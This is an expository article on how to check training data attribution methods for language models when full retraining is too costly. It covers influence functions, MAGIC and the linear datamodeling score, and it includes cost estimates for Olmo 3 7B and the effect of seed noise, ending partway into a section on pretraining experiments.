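# Validating pretraining data attribution when full retraining is infeasible

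## What attribution claims and why it cannot be checked by retraining a large model

Training data attribution methods trace a machine learning model's behaviour back to the data it was trained on. For a language model, the data are documents, mostly web pages, papers and computer code, and an attribution method scores each document by how much it contributed to a chosen output. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or harmful examples, choose better training data and study where a behaviour came from. For example, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) scored each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a training corpus by how much it improved a model's answers to questions about biosecurity.

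A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. Its loss on a passage measures how badly it predicts that passage. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average loss over the corpus. An attribution method looks for the causes of a particular output, called the query. The query is usually the loss on one piece of text, such as a sentence the model has written or the answer to a factual question.

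A score of this kind makes a causal claim, and the plainest way to state the claim is as a counterfactual: without this document, the loss on the query would have differed by so much. That difference is the leave-one-out effect. Let $D$ be the corpus, $z$ a document in it, $q$ the query, $\theta(D)$ the parameters that result from training on $D$, and $L(q,\theta)$ the loss on the query. Then

$$\Delta(q,z) = L\big(q,\theta(D\setminus\{z\})\big) - L\big(q,\theta(D)\big).$$

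A positive value means that the model predicts the query worse without $z$, so $z$ had helped. A negative value means that $z$ had got in the way. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define the effect in this form and treat retraining as the idealized method that practical ones try to imitate. (Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same corpus already differ a little.)

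The definition can undervalue repeated information. Suppose that two documents state a fact that appears nowhere else in the corpus. Removing either one may leave the loss almost unchanged, because the other still teaches the fact, so both get a score near zero even though the model would not know the fact without them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this by averaging a document's effect over every possible subset of the other documents. Computing it exactly takes $2^N$ training runs for $N$ documents, as Quirke and colleagues note, or about $10^{30}$ runs for a corpus of just 100 documents. Most methods therefore estimate the leave-one-out effect and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of its members, which is badly wrong for the two documents above.

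### Estimating the effect without retraining

Nearly all the methods start from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. Gradient similarity compares a document's gradient with the query's. If the two point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on the document also lowers it on the query. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) classes TracIn and LESS as gradient-similarity methods.

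Gradient similarity leaves out the rest of the corpus, which also pulls on the parameters. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, bring it in. Give the loss on document $z$ a weight of $1+\epsilon$ in the training objective, so that $\epsilon=0$ is ordinary training and $\epsilon=-1$ is removal. If training has reached a unique minimum, calculus gives the direction and speed at which the minimum moves as $\epsilon$ starts to change. Extending that straight line all the way to $\epsilon=-1$ gives an estimate of the new parameters, and multiplying by the query's gradient turns it into an estimate of the change in query loss:

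$$\Delta(q,z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Here $\nabla L(q)$ and $\nabla L(z)$ are the gradients of the query and the document, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature, or how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. Its inverse shrinks the directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the other documents hold the parameters in place, and enlarges the flat directions, where a single document can move the parameters further. Many papers drop the factor $1/N$, which does not affect the ranking. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) puts a minus sign in front because it measures the effect of adding weight to a document.

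The approximation is very accurate when its assumptions hold. For example, a one-parameter model that minimises squared error on 100 numbers learns their average. If that average is 4, removing a 10 from the data changes it to 3.939, and the influence formula gives 3.940.

Neural networks do not meet the assumptions. Bae and colleagues call the link to the counterfactual tenuous because the derivation requires a unique optimum that training has reached, and training of large language models stops well short of one. The formula also does not account for when in training a document appeared. In addition, the Hessian of a large model is too big to compute directly. With seven billion parameters it has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, and inverting it by ordinary means would take over a million times as many operations as training the model. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual first fix, which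 is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a better-behaved approximation, and add a small constant along its diagonal so that an inverse exists.

The named methods differ mainly in how they further reduce computation and memory. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the result by measuring how much the gradients vary in each direction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, EK-FAC stores two matrices of 17 million entries each, whereas the layer's exact curvature matrix would have 280 trillion.

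*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shrinks each gradient by random projection. It then treats the network as if it were a logistic regression, a simple model with a good leave-one-out approximation, and averages over a handful of trained models. LoGRA also compresses gradients, but does so layer by layer as they are computed, so it never has to store the full-size gradient in memory. TrackStar adds several corrections to the compression. It divides gradients by the optimizer's running record of their typical size, estimates curvature from products of gradients, and rescales every gradient to the same length so that documents with unusually large gradients do not always rank highest.

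MAGIC and SOURCE follow the training process. MAGIC attaches a weight to every training example and differentiates the query loss with respect to those weights, back through every update of the run. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing examples completely is still a linear extrapolation. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. Bae and colleagues used six saved checkpoints in their experiments, whereas full unrolling needs every intermediate state. Both methods require access to the training run. Quirke and colleagues point out that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the final weights, this limits the methods to fine-tuning that researchers do themselves.

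Unlike the other methods, BM25 uses no gradients or anything else from the model. It is a standard search engine formula that researchers use as a baseline. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the document's length.

### What the direct check would cost

Olmo 3 7B, a model with seven billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, is about as favourable a case as exists at this size. It has an open recipe: the institute released the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints, so an outsider could in principle repeat the training with one document missing. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining in a single pass over the corpus. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and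 four to compute the gradients. One run therefore takes about

$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (5.93\times10^{12}) \approx 2.5\times10^{23}$$

operations. (Two shorter stages, of 100 billion and 50 billion tokens, would add about 2.5 per cent.) The reported speed, 7,700 tokens per second on each of 512 H100 processors, puts that at a little over 17 days, or 214,000 processor-hours. At 2 dollars an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use to cost the larger 32-billion-parameter model, the bill is about 430,000 dollars.

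A well-funded laboratory can afford one training run, but measuring leave-one-out effects takes a new run for every document. The training mix contains 3.87 billion documents. That figure seems to include repeats, since the mix lists 526 million code documents from a pool of only 167 million. Removing a document properly means removing all its copies, so only distinct documents need their own runs. Even if only a third of the documents were distinct, the runs would still take about 60 million years on the same machines.

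A more modest plan is to check only a sample of training examples. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for large corpora, did this on GPT2-small, a model with about 124 million parameters. It picked 50 training examples at random before computing any attribution scores. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of those examples, for a total of 2,550 runs. The initial parameters, data order and batches stayed the same within each seed. The table gives the cost of the same design on Olmo 3 7B, alongside cheaper and more expensive designs.

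| Check on Olmo 3 7B | Training runs | Operations | Time on 512 H100s | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal, one model | 1 | $2.5\times10^{23}$ | 17 days | 430,000 |
| 50 documents, one seed | 51 | $1.3\times10^{25}$ | 2.4 years | 22 million |
| 50 documents, 50 seeds | 2,550 | $6.4\times10^{26}$ | 120 years | 1.1 billion |
| Every document, one seed | 3.87 billion | $9.6\times10^{32}$ | 184 million years | 1.7 quadrillion |

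The cost does not grow with the number of queries, because the same retrained model can be used for all of them; *LoRIF* covers 487 queries with the same runs. But even with a billion dollars to spend, a sample of 50 documents would be of little use at this scale. The average document in the mix is about 1,500 tokens long, roughly one part in four billion of the training data. Nearly every document drawn at random will have no detectable effect on a given query, and differences between training runs would probably hide the few small effects that exist. Drawing the sample from the top of a method's list would give larger effects to measure, but it would not reveal influential documents that the method missed.

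### Why a convincing list is not evidence

Reading the highest-ranked documents and judging whether they make sense avoids retraining, but Park and colleagues find this subjective and often unreliable, though useful as a sanity check. If the query is a sentence about the boiling point of ethanol and the list consists of chemistry pages, the attribution method appears to work. They note that in computer vision, however, two images can look alike without one having a matching influence on how the model treats the other.

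Relevance alone cannot distinguish a method that finds causes from a search engine, as BM25 shows most clearly. BM25 uses only the text of the query and the documents, so it would return the same chemistry pages for a model trained on them, a model that had never seen them, and an untrained network with random parameters. The list would look equally convincing in all three cases, but in the last two the pages could not have influenced the model's output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes lexical similarity from causal influence, and in one of its worked examples BM25 too retrieves a relevant passage.

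A page's subject is a poor guide to its influence, so a reader can also overlook pages that mattered. A model's answer to a sum may depend on thousands of pages that taught it to add, none of which contains the two numbers in question, and a reader would discard those pages as noise. Conversely, a page that states the answer word for word may have had almost no effect, because many other pages state it too or because it appeared early in training and later training overwrote what the model learned from it.

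Practical usefulness is better evidence than appearance, but it doesn't directly test counterfactual prediction. Developers often judge attribution scores by whether they help to detect mislabelled examples, trace facts or select training data. Bae and colleagues caution that the connection between these tasks and counterfactual prediction is often unclear. A method might pick good training data simply because it favours clean text on the right topic. That may not matter to a developer who only wants better data, but it matters to anyone claiming that a particular document caused a particular behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) observes that work on designing methods and work on evaluating them have largely developed separately, because exact counterfactuals require retraining.

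### The substitutes

Researchers have found four ways to keep some of the causal content of the direct check with a feasible amount of compute. One is to use a smaller model. GPT2-small takes less than a fiftieth as much compute per token to train as Olmo 3 7B, and experimenters also shrink the corpus, so they can retrain hundreds of copies on random subsets of the data and compare the outcomes with the attribution scores. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the two agree. This method still involves real retraining, but not of the large model whose attributions need validating.

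Researchers can also remove documents in groups, such as those a method ranks highest or all text of a known kind. A group has a bigger effect than a single document, so a few retrained models may be enough to detect it. However, measuring the total effect does not show how much each document contributed.

Experimenters can also reverse the procedure by adding marked documents or invented facts to the corpus before training. They then know in advance which documents could have taught the model something that appears nowhere else. A single training run can include many such tests, even when the model is too large to retrain repeatedly. But the planted text has to be unusual, and most of what a model learns comes from ordinary text that overlaps with much other text.

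The last option is to intervene on the finished model, for instance by taking one extra training step on a retrieved document and measuring how the probability of the query changes. This takes little enough compute to do on the large model itself. However, it measures the document's effect on a model that has already been trained, which may be quite different from its effect during the original training.

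## What the right answer is when training is random

All these substitutes compare attribution scores with a measured effect of the data, so the choice of effect matters. The leave-one-out formula treats the trained parameters $\theta(D)$ as if the corpus alone determined them, but they also depend on the random starting parameters, the order of the documents and, in many networks, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A number called the seed controls these random choices. Two runs with different seeds often differ more in query loss than two runs that differ by one document. Researchers disagree about what an attribution score should predict in that situation.

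### How many runs it takes to see one document

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise in small image classifiers. They treat a trained model as one draw from a probability distribution that depends on the data, so the leave-one-out effect also has a mean and a spread. Their training sets, of 150 handwritten digits and 500 colour photographs, were small enough that they could remove every image in turn and record the effect on every test image, giving 135,000 and 250,000 pairs respectively. For each training set, they ran training from 10 random starting points and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested whether each pair's effect stood out from the noise, with a p-value near zero meaning that it did.

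The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. It fell to 0.025 and 0.49 when the starting parameters were fixed and only the batches varied, so the starting point contributed more noise than the data order. Larger networks were noisier, and a vision transformer averaged 0.79 on the digits even with a fixed starting point. Pure noise should average about 0.5, so the higher values suggest that the test is miscalibrated, probably because it compares models from different starting points as well as matched ones. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities.

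Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs whose effect is consistent across runs. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. The conditions were favourable, since each image made up at least 1/500 of the training data, far more than any single document contributes to a pretraining corpus.

The obvious remedy is to average over many runs. Suppose that removing a document raises the query loss by 0.001 on average. An experimenter trains pairs of models, one with the document and one without, and uses the same seed within each pair. The differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average of $n$ differences has a standard error of $0.01/\sqrt{n}$. For the effect to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for telling it from zero, the experimenter needs

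$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 0.01}{0.001}\right)^2=400$$

pairs, or 800 models. Even then the experiment would detect the effect only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Detecting it four times in five takes about 800 pairs. At 430,000 dollars per run of Olmo 3 7B, the 400 pairs would cost about 340 million dollars for one document. A second document would add only 400 runs, because the models trained on the full corpus can serve both comparisons.

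The number of pairs needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect, so a document with half the effect needs 1,600 pairs. Pairing the seeds helps because it cancels much of the variation the two models share. If each model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the experimenter used unrelated seeds, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.07, and detecting the same effect would take 20,000 pairs.

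In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, removed single examples and compared the outcomes with predictions from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step. The correlation was close to zero across individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the models trained with and without each example used unrelated seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A poor match with a single retraining run is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method.

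### What a score should predict

One response is to remove the randomness. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the starting parameters and the data order, so that each choice of training data leads to exactly one model. The score should then predict how that model would have turned out with different data. They argue that this is often what people want to know, because someone investigating a model is asking about that model, and an average over models that nobody trained doesn't answer their question well.

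Their argument rests on a standard decomposition of the error. Let $f$ be the query loss after training on some altered dataset, which varies from run to run, and let $\hat f$ be a method's prediction of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The first term is the method's error in predicting the average run, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between runs, which no prediction from the data alone can remove. Holding the randomness fixed makes the second term zero, so perfect prediction becomes possible in principle. MAGIC predicts almost perfectly in this setting when experimenters drop a small random part of the data.

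Even with a fixed seed, the counterfactual depends on how the document is removed. If every later document moves forward one place, all the later batches change, which may be as disruptive as a new seed. MAGIC avoids this by setting the document's weight to zero and leaving the rest of the schedule unchanged. It requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a document's weight roughly doubles the change in the outcome. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth and need modification. A simple workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data in those steps.

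An effect that exists under only one data order may be real for one model but not help predict the next model's behavior. A developer choosing data for a future model needs the expected effect, which is the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by averaging influence scores from models trained with several seeds. In the paper's experiments, this often raised the rank correlation with retrained models from about 0.5 to 0.6. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect single-model method would also give the expected effect, by averaging over seeds, whereas a method that predicts only the average cannot recover the effect for any particular run. Averaging over seeds is little help for a large language model, because there is usually only one full training run.

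Mlodozeniec and colleagues think that even the expected effect leaves out too much. Suppose that every model trained with a certain document has a query loss of 2, while without it half the models have a loss of 1 and half a loss of 3. The document's average effect is zero, but removing it makes the loss vary between training runs. They propose that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of trained models changes. Researchers can then measure the change in mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to become the other.

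The choice of statistic affects which data rank as most influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained small networks without random subsets of the data and ranked the subsets by influence. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by Wasserstein distance shared 47 per cent of their members on the concrete data and 54 per cent on handwritten digits. For change in mean and change in variance, the overlap was only 8 and 11 per cent, about what two random rankings would give. A method can therefore predict average effects well and still miss the data that make training unpredictable. However, estimating a variance or a whole distribution usually takes more runs than estimating a mean.

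Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, start from the other end and ask what influence functions already compute. They divide the gap between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the influence calculation starts from the trained model.
- The constant that practitioners add to the curvature matrix, called damping, holds the new parameters close to the old ones.
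- The model had not finished converging, so further training changes it whether or not the document is there.
- The calculation extends a straight line from a tiny change in weight to complete removal.
- The software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

The last two are errors in the ordinary sense. Bae and colleagues regard the first three as differences between two questions, and they define the question that influence functions do answer. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. The PBRF for removing document $z$ is

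$$\theta_{-z}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac{1}{N}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data, with $D_i$ (a Bregman divergence) measuring the change on document $i$. The middle term raises the loss on $z$. The last term, whose strength is the damping constant $\lambda$, penalises movement of the parameters. In effect, the PBRF describes a finished model that unlearns one document while changing as little else as possible.

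To compare the targets, Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network on a tenth of a standard set of handwritten digits and removed random training examples one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measured outcomes. A warm start means continuing training from the parameters already learned.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from a warm start | PBRF |
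|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The right-hand column is good evidence that influence functions approximate the PBRF. The first column is harder to interpret because each removed example had only one retraining run, and seed noise would also produce near-zero correlations. The results of Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that averaging over enough seeds might have raised these correlations. Nguyen and colleagues did average, and their gradient-based scores tracked the effect of one extra training step on an image but not the mean effect of retraining without it. That fits the view that these scores describe a local change to a finished model. But their averages covered only 10 starting points, whereas the concrete experiment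 needed hundreds of seeds.

The PBRF has become a common justification for influence functions in language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it because the classical derivation does not hold for networks that have not converged. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual damped calculation as the exact influence for the PBRF. That calculation can be exact only for the slope at the document's full weight, so predicting the effect of removing the document completely still requires a linear extrapolation from that slope.

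Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect influence functions more closely to retraining. They prove that if training runs long enough, with shrinking steps, and settles in a local minimum, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. Shifting each trained model by its influence estimate gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining would produce. The proof drops the least realistic classical assumption, that there is a single best set of parameters, but it still requires training to reach a minimum, which pretraining of large language models does not do.

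The right target depends on the use. The PBRF may be enough for finding mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues argue. It is a weak substitute for retraining when the claim is that a model would not have acquired some behaviour without a document, because it holds the finished model's other predictions in place. If the document changed what the model learned from later data, retraining without it would undo those changes, but the PBRF mostly would not.

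### Why single effects do not add up

Even with unlimited training runs and an agreed target, the effects of single documents would not determine the effect of a group. Suppose again that only two documents state a certain fact, and that the query loss is 1 if the model was trained on at least one of them and 5 if it was trained on neither. Each document has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but removing both raises the loss by 4.

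Adding up the effects of removing each document alone can also overstate the effect of removing both. Suppose that one document says an author was born in the same town as a certain painter, another gives the painter's birthplace, and the query is about where the author was born. If the model needs both documents to answer, removing either or both raises the loss by 4, so the individual effects add up to 8, twice the joint effect. The Shapley value gives each document a score of 2 in both examples. These scores add up to the right total, but they don't distinguish two documents that can replace each other from two that are both essential.

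More accurate derivatives do not solve the problem. Let $w$ be the combined weight of the two documents that state the same fact, with $w=2$ when both are present, and suppose that the query loss is

$$L(w)=1+4e^{-5w}.$$

Removing one document raises the loss by 0.027 and removing both raises it by 4.0. An influence function uses the slope at $w=2$, which is about −0.0009. It therefore predicts a rise of 0.0009 for one document and 0.0018 for both. The slope is correct, but the loss curve is nearly flat once the model has both documents, so a straight line drawn from there misses the steep part.

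Experiments also show that linear predictions get worse as more data is removed. In a digit classifier, Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply with the share of examples removed. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC predicted the effect of removing 1 per cent of the data almost perfectly but did worse at 20 per cent, although its derivatives are exact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists missed group effects and sensitivity to retraining noise among the reasons that researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as a target. Missed group effects are an especially serious problem for common facts, which makes these facts awkward test cases for fact tracing. A web corpus may state a common fact thousands of times, so each page can have a low score even if the pages together have a large effect.

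### Leave-one-out measurements that average over seeds

The leave-one-out experiment in *LoRIF* targets the expected effect, using a design close to the paired one above. It took 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small. The full training set was 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Under each of 50 seeds, *LoRIF* left out 50 random sequences, one at a time. Each run made three passes over the data in batches of eight.

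To keep the pairs matched, they left a batch with seven sequences after deleting one, instead of pulling the next sequence forward. They also turned off dropout and made the hardware's calculations repeatable. For each query, they averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds and the attribution scores over the 50 models trained on all the data. They then computed the rank correlation between the averaged scores and the measured effects across the 50 removed sequences.

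The mean correlation over queries was 0.365 for LoGRA (95 per cent interval 0.353 to 0.377) and 0.397 for LoRIF (0.385 to 0.408). Both methods therefore provide some information about single removals, including removals that neither would have identified as important, but they are far from reproducing the measured order.

Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the measurements. With 50 seeds, two standard errors equal 0.28 of the standard deviation of the paired differences, so smaller effects are still hard to distinguish from zero. Noise in the measured effects also limits the correlation that even a perfect method could reach, which is called the noise ceiling. For instance, if half the variance in the averaged effects were noise, an observed correlation of 0.40 would correspond to about 0.57 with the true effects. *LoRIF* gives no noise ceiling for this experiment, so it is unclear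 how much of the shortfall is the methods' own error. The intervals are also narrower than they should be for a general claim, because they reflect the choice of queries but not the choice of 50 sequences or 50 seeds. Each sequence was about a thousandth of the training data, a far larger share than it would be in pretraining, where the same design would have much less signal.

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) shows how seed noise affects conclusions about particular documents. The researchers examined whether volunteers' edits adding animal welfare material to Wikipedia influence language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages from these edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and scored each passage with MAGIC. An earlier pilot had suggested that scores from a single seed could be misleading, so they repeated the procedure with five data orders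 for each of two sets of queries, for a total of ten runs.

On questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers' edits under every data order. On other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten did, which is about chance. The ranking of individual edits was less stable. The most consistent one, about a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens, reached the top ten in four of the five orders, and several others did in three. Brazilek and colleagues therefore name an edit as influential only if it reached the top ten under at least three orders.

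Their internal check did not reveal this instability. In each run they left out five subsets of the passages and compared the predicted outcomes with the actual ones, and the rank correlation was 1.00 every time. This is a modest test, since a random ordering of five subsets is correct once in 120 attempts, though getting it right ten times in a row by chance is very unlikely. More importantly, each check covered only one data order. It could confirm that the scores were right for that model, but not whether another order would have produced a different ranking. Perfect results on this check therefore don't show that a single-model method is a reliable guide to the expected effect.

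In the same study, Brazilek and colleagues note that the facts in the edits also appear in news coverage, trade publications and press releases, and they expect these sources to strengthen the edits' influence on frontier models. The fine-tuning set contained only Wikipedia passages. A model pretrained on the other sources as well could learn many of the same facts without the edits, so removing any one edit would probably have less effect than the fine-tuning scores imply.

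## Retraining small models on random subsets

Removing a random half of the corpus changes the query loss far more than removing one document, which usually has a smaller effect than changing the seed. Suppose that each of a million documents raises or lowers the query loss by 0.00001, with about equal numbers of each, and that the effects add up. The loss then varies between random halves with a standard deviation of 0.005, or 500 times the effect of one document. Each retraining run also tests the whole corpus at once, because every document is either included or left out.

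The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, measures how well an attribution method's scores predict the query loss of models trained on random subsets of the data.

### Computing the score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, each with the same fraction $\alpha$ of the documents.
2. Train a model on each subset, ideally with several seeds, and average the query loss over the seeds to get $\bar L_j(q)$.
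3. Add up the attribution scores of the documents in each subset, $g_j(q)=\sum_{z\in S_j}s_q(z)$, where a positive score means that the document lowers the loss.
4. For each query, compute the Spearman rank correlation between $g_j(q)$ and $-\bar L_j(q)$ across the $M$ subsets.
5. Average the correlations over the queries.

A Spearman correlation of 1 means the two lists put the subsets in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Park and colleagues sum the scores because nearly all attribution methods are additive, either by design or because they extrapolate along a straight line, as influence functions do. Their definition uses one model per subset, but training several with different seeds reduces noise.

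For example, a method might give four documents, A, B, C and D, scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1. With $\alpha=1/2$, there are six possible subsets of two documents. An experimenter trains a model on each subset and measures how much training reduces the query loss.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured loss reduction | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
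| A, D | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| B, C | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 5 |
| B, D | 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| C, D | −1 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

Four of the ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences $d_j^2$ add up to 4, and

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{6\times35}=0.886.$$

Both disagreements occur because the method scored D lower than C, even though D seems to help more. A with D did better than A with C, and B with D did better than B with C. Swapping the scores of C and D would raise the correlation to 1.

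Only the order matters, so scores of 300, 100, 0 and −100 would also give 0.886. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that the predicted changes are the right size. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, so they had to rescale them to fit on the same plot as the measured losses.

The number of subsets, $M$, limits how precisely the correlation can be estimated. If the scores had no relation to the outcomes, the correlation for one query would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, or 0.10 with 100 subsets and 0.05 with 400. Averaging over queries reduces this error, but by less than it would if each query had its own retrained models. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 models are enough in practice.

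### The noise ceiling

Seed noise puts a ceiling on LDS, as it does on leave-one-out correlations. Write the measured outcome for subset $S$ as $Y=m(S)+e$, where $m(S)$ is the average over seeds and $e$ is the seed noise. Let $\sigma_S^2$ be the variance of $m(S)$ between subsets and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the noise. The noise is independent of the subset, so the correlation between the perfect prediction $m(S)$ and the measurement is

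$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,\,m+e)}{\sigma_S\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_e^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

The noise ceiling is therefore the square root of the share of the variance that comes from the subset. If signal and noise have equal variance, the ceiling is $\sqrt{1/2}=0.71$. Averaging over four seeds divides the noise variance by four and raises the ceiling to $\sqrt{1/1.25}=0.89$. (The derivation is for the ordinary Pearson correlation. For a rank correlation between normally distributed quantities, the ceiling is slightly lower, at 0.69 instead of 0.71.)

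Experimenters can estimate the ceiling on the LDS by training two models with different seeds on each subset. The correlation between the two sets of outcomes equals the share of the variance due to the choice of subset, and the square root of that correlation is the ceiling. If the two sets correlate at 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5, and an LDS of 0.4 is a very good result. Without an estimate of the ceiling, experimenters can't tell whether a low score is due to a poor method or noisy models.

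Noise may also explain why methods that fail a leave-one-out test can pass this one. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, applied both tests to nine attribution algorithms on 5,000 images of handwritten digits. With logistic regression, all nine did better than chance on both tests. With a small neural network, none did well on leave-one-out, but six still beat chance on LDS. The larger changes in the data probably made real effects easier to detect. But the two tests also have different targets, so a method could do better on one than the other even without noise.

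### Scores after fine-tuning

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text from WikiText. They used 50 queries and 400 retrained models, and resampled the models to get 95 per cent intervals.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
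| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

Methods that follow the training run more closely rank higher, and EK-FAC and TrackStar come last because they use only the final model. Quirke and colleagues think TrackStar's lower score comes from compressing the gradients.

The gap between MAGIC and the other methods is largely due to the setting. Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC for retrained models that share their starting parameters and data order, which removes the noise ceiling. Quirke and colleagues' retrained models must also have shared nearly all their randomness, because the square of MAGIC's 0.979 is 0.958, which leaves at most about 4 per cent of the variance in outcomes to noise. MAGIC can also capture effects that are specific to that training run and would vanish under another data order. EK-FAC cannot represent such effects, so its 0.257 may understate how well it predicts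 the average over seeds.

MAGIC's linear predictions get worse as more data is dropped. Ilyas and Engstrom got their best results by dropping 1 per cent of the training set, or about 46 of the 4,608 passages in their GPT-2 experiment. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 at this fraction, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

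MAGIC is accurate, but each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so a single query about Olmo 3 7B would cost between 1.3 and 2.2 million dollars. Ilyas and Engstrom also had to keep the derivatives from blowing up, so they added a small constant inside a square root in the optimizer. Quirke and colleagues describe this setting as sensitive.

Most published LDS figures for language models come from fine-tuning, mainly because it takes little compute. Ilyas and Engstrom's GPT-2 runs each make four passes over about 2.4 million tokens. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, 400 such runs take about $2.8\times10^{18}$ operations, roughly 1/90,000 of a single training run of Olmo 3 7B.

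Fine-tuning is also an easier setting for attribution. Every run starts from the same pretrained parameters, which removes the random starting point, the largest source of noise in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Training is short, and each passage makes up a far larger share of the data than a web page does in pretraining. A high score after fine-tuning is evidence that a method can explain what a few million tokens added to an existing model, but not that it can trace where the rest of the model's knowledge came from.

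### Scores after pretraining

In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) trained language models with 50 million parameters on subsets of a 10-billion-token pool of web text. They chose this size because the test requires retraining a model for every subset. One pass over the whole pool would take about $3\times10^{18}$ operations, or 1/80,000 of the Olmo 3 7B training run. The queries were five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning questions.

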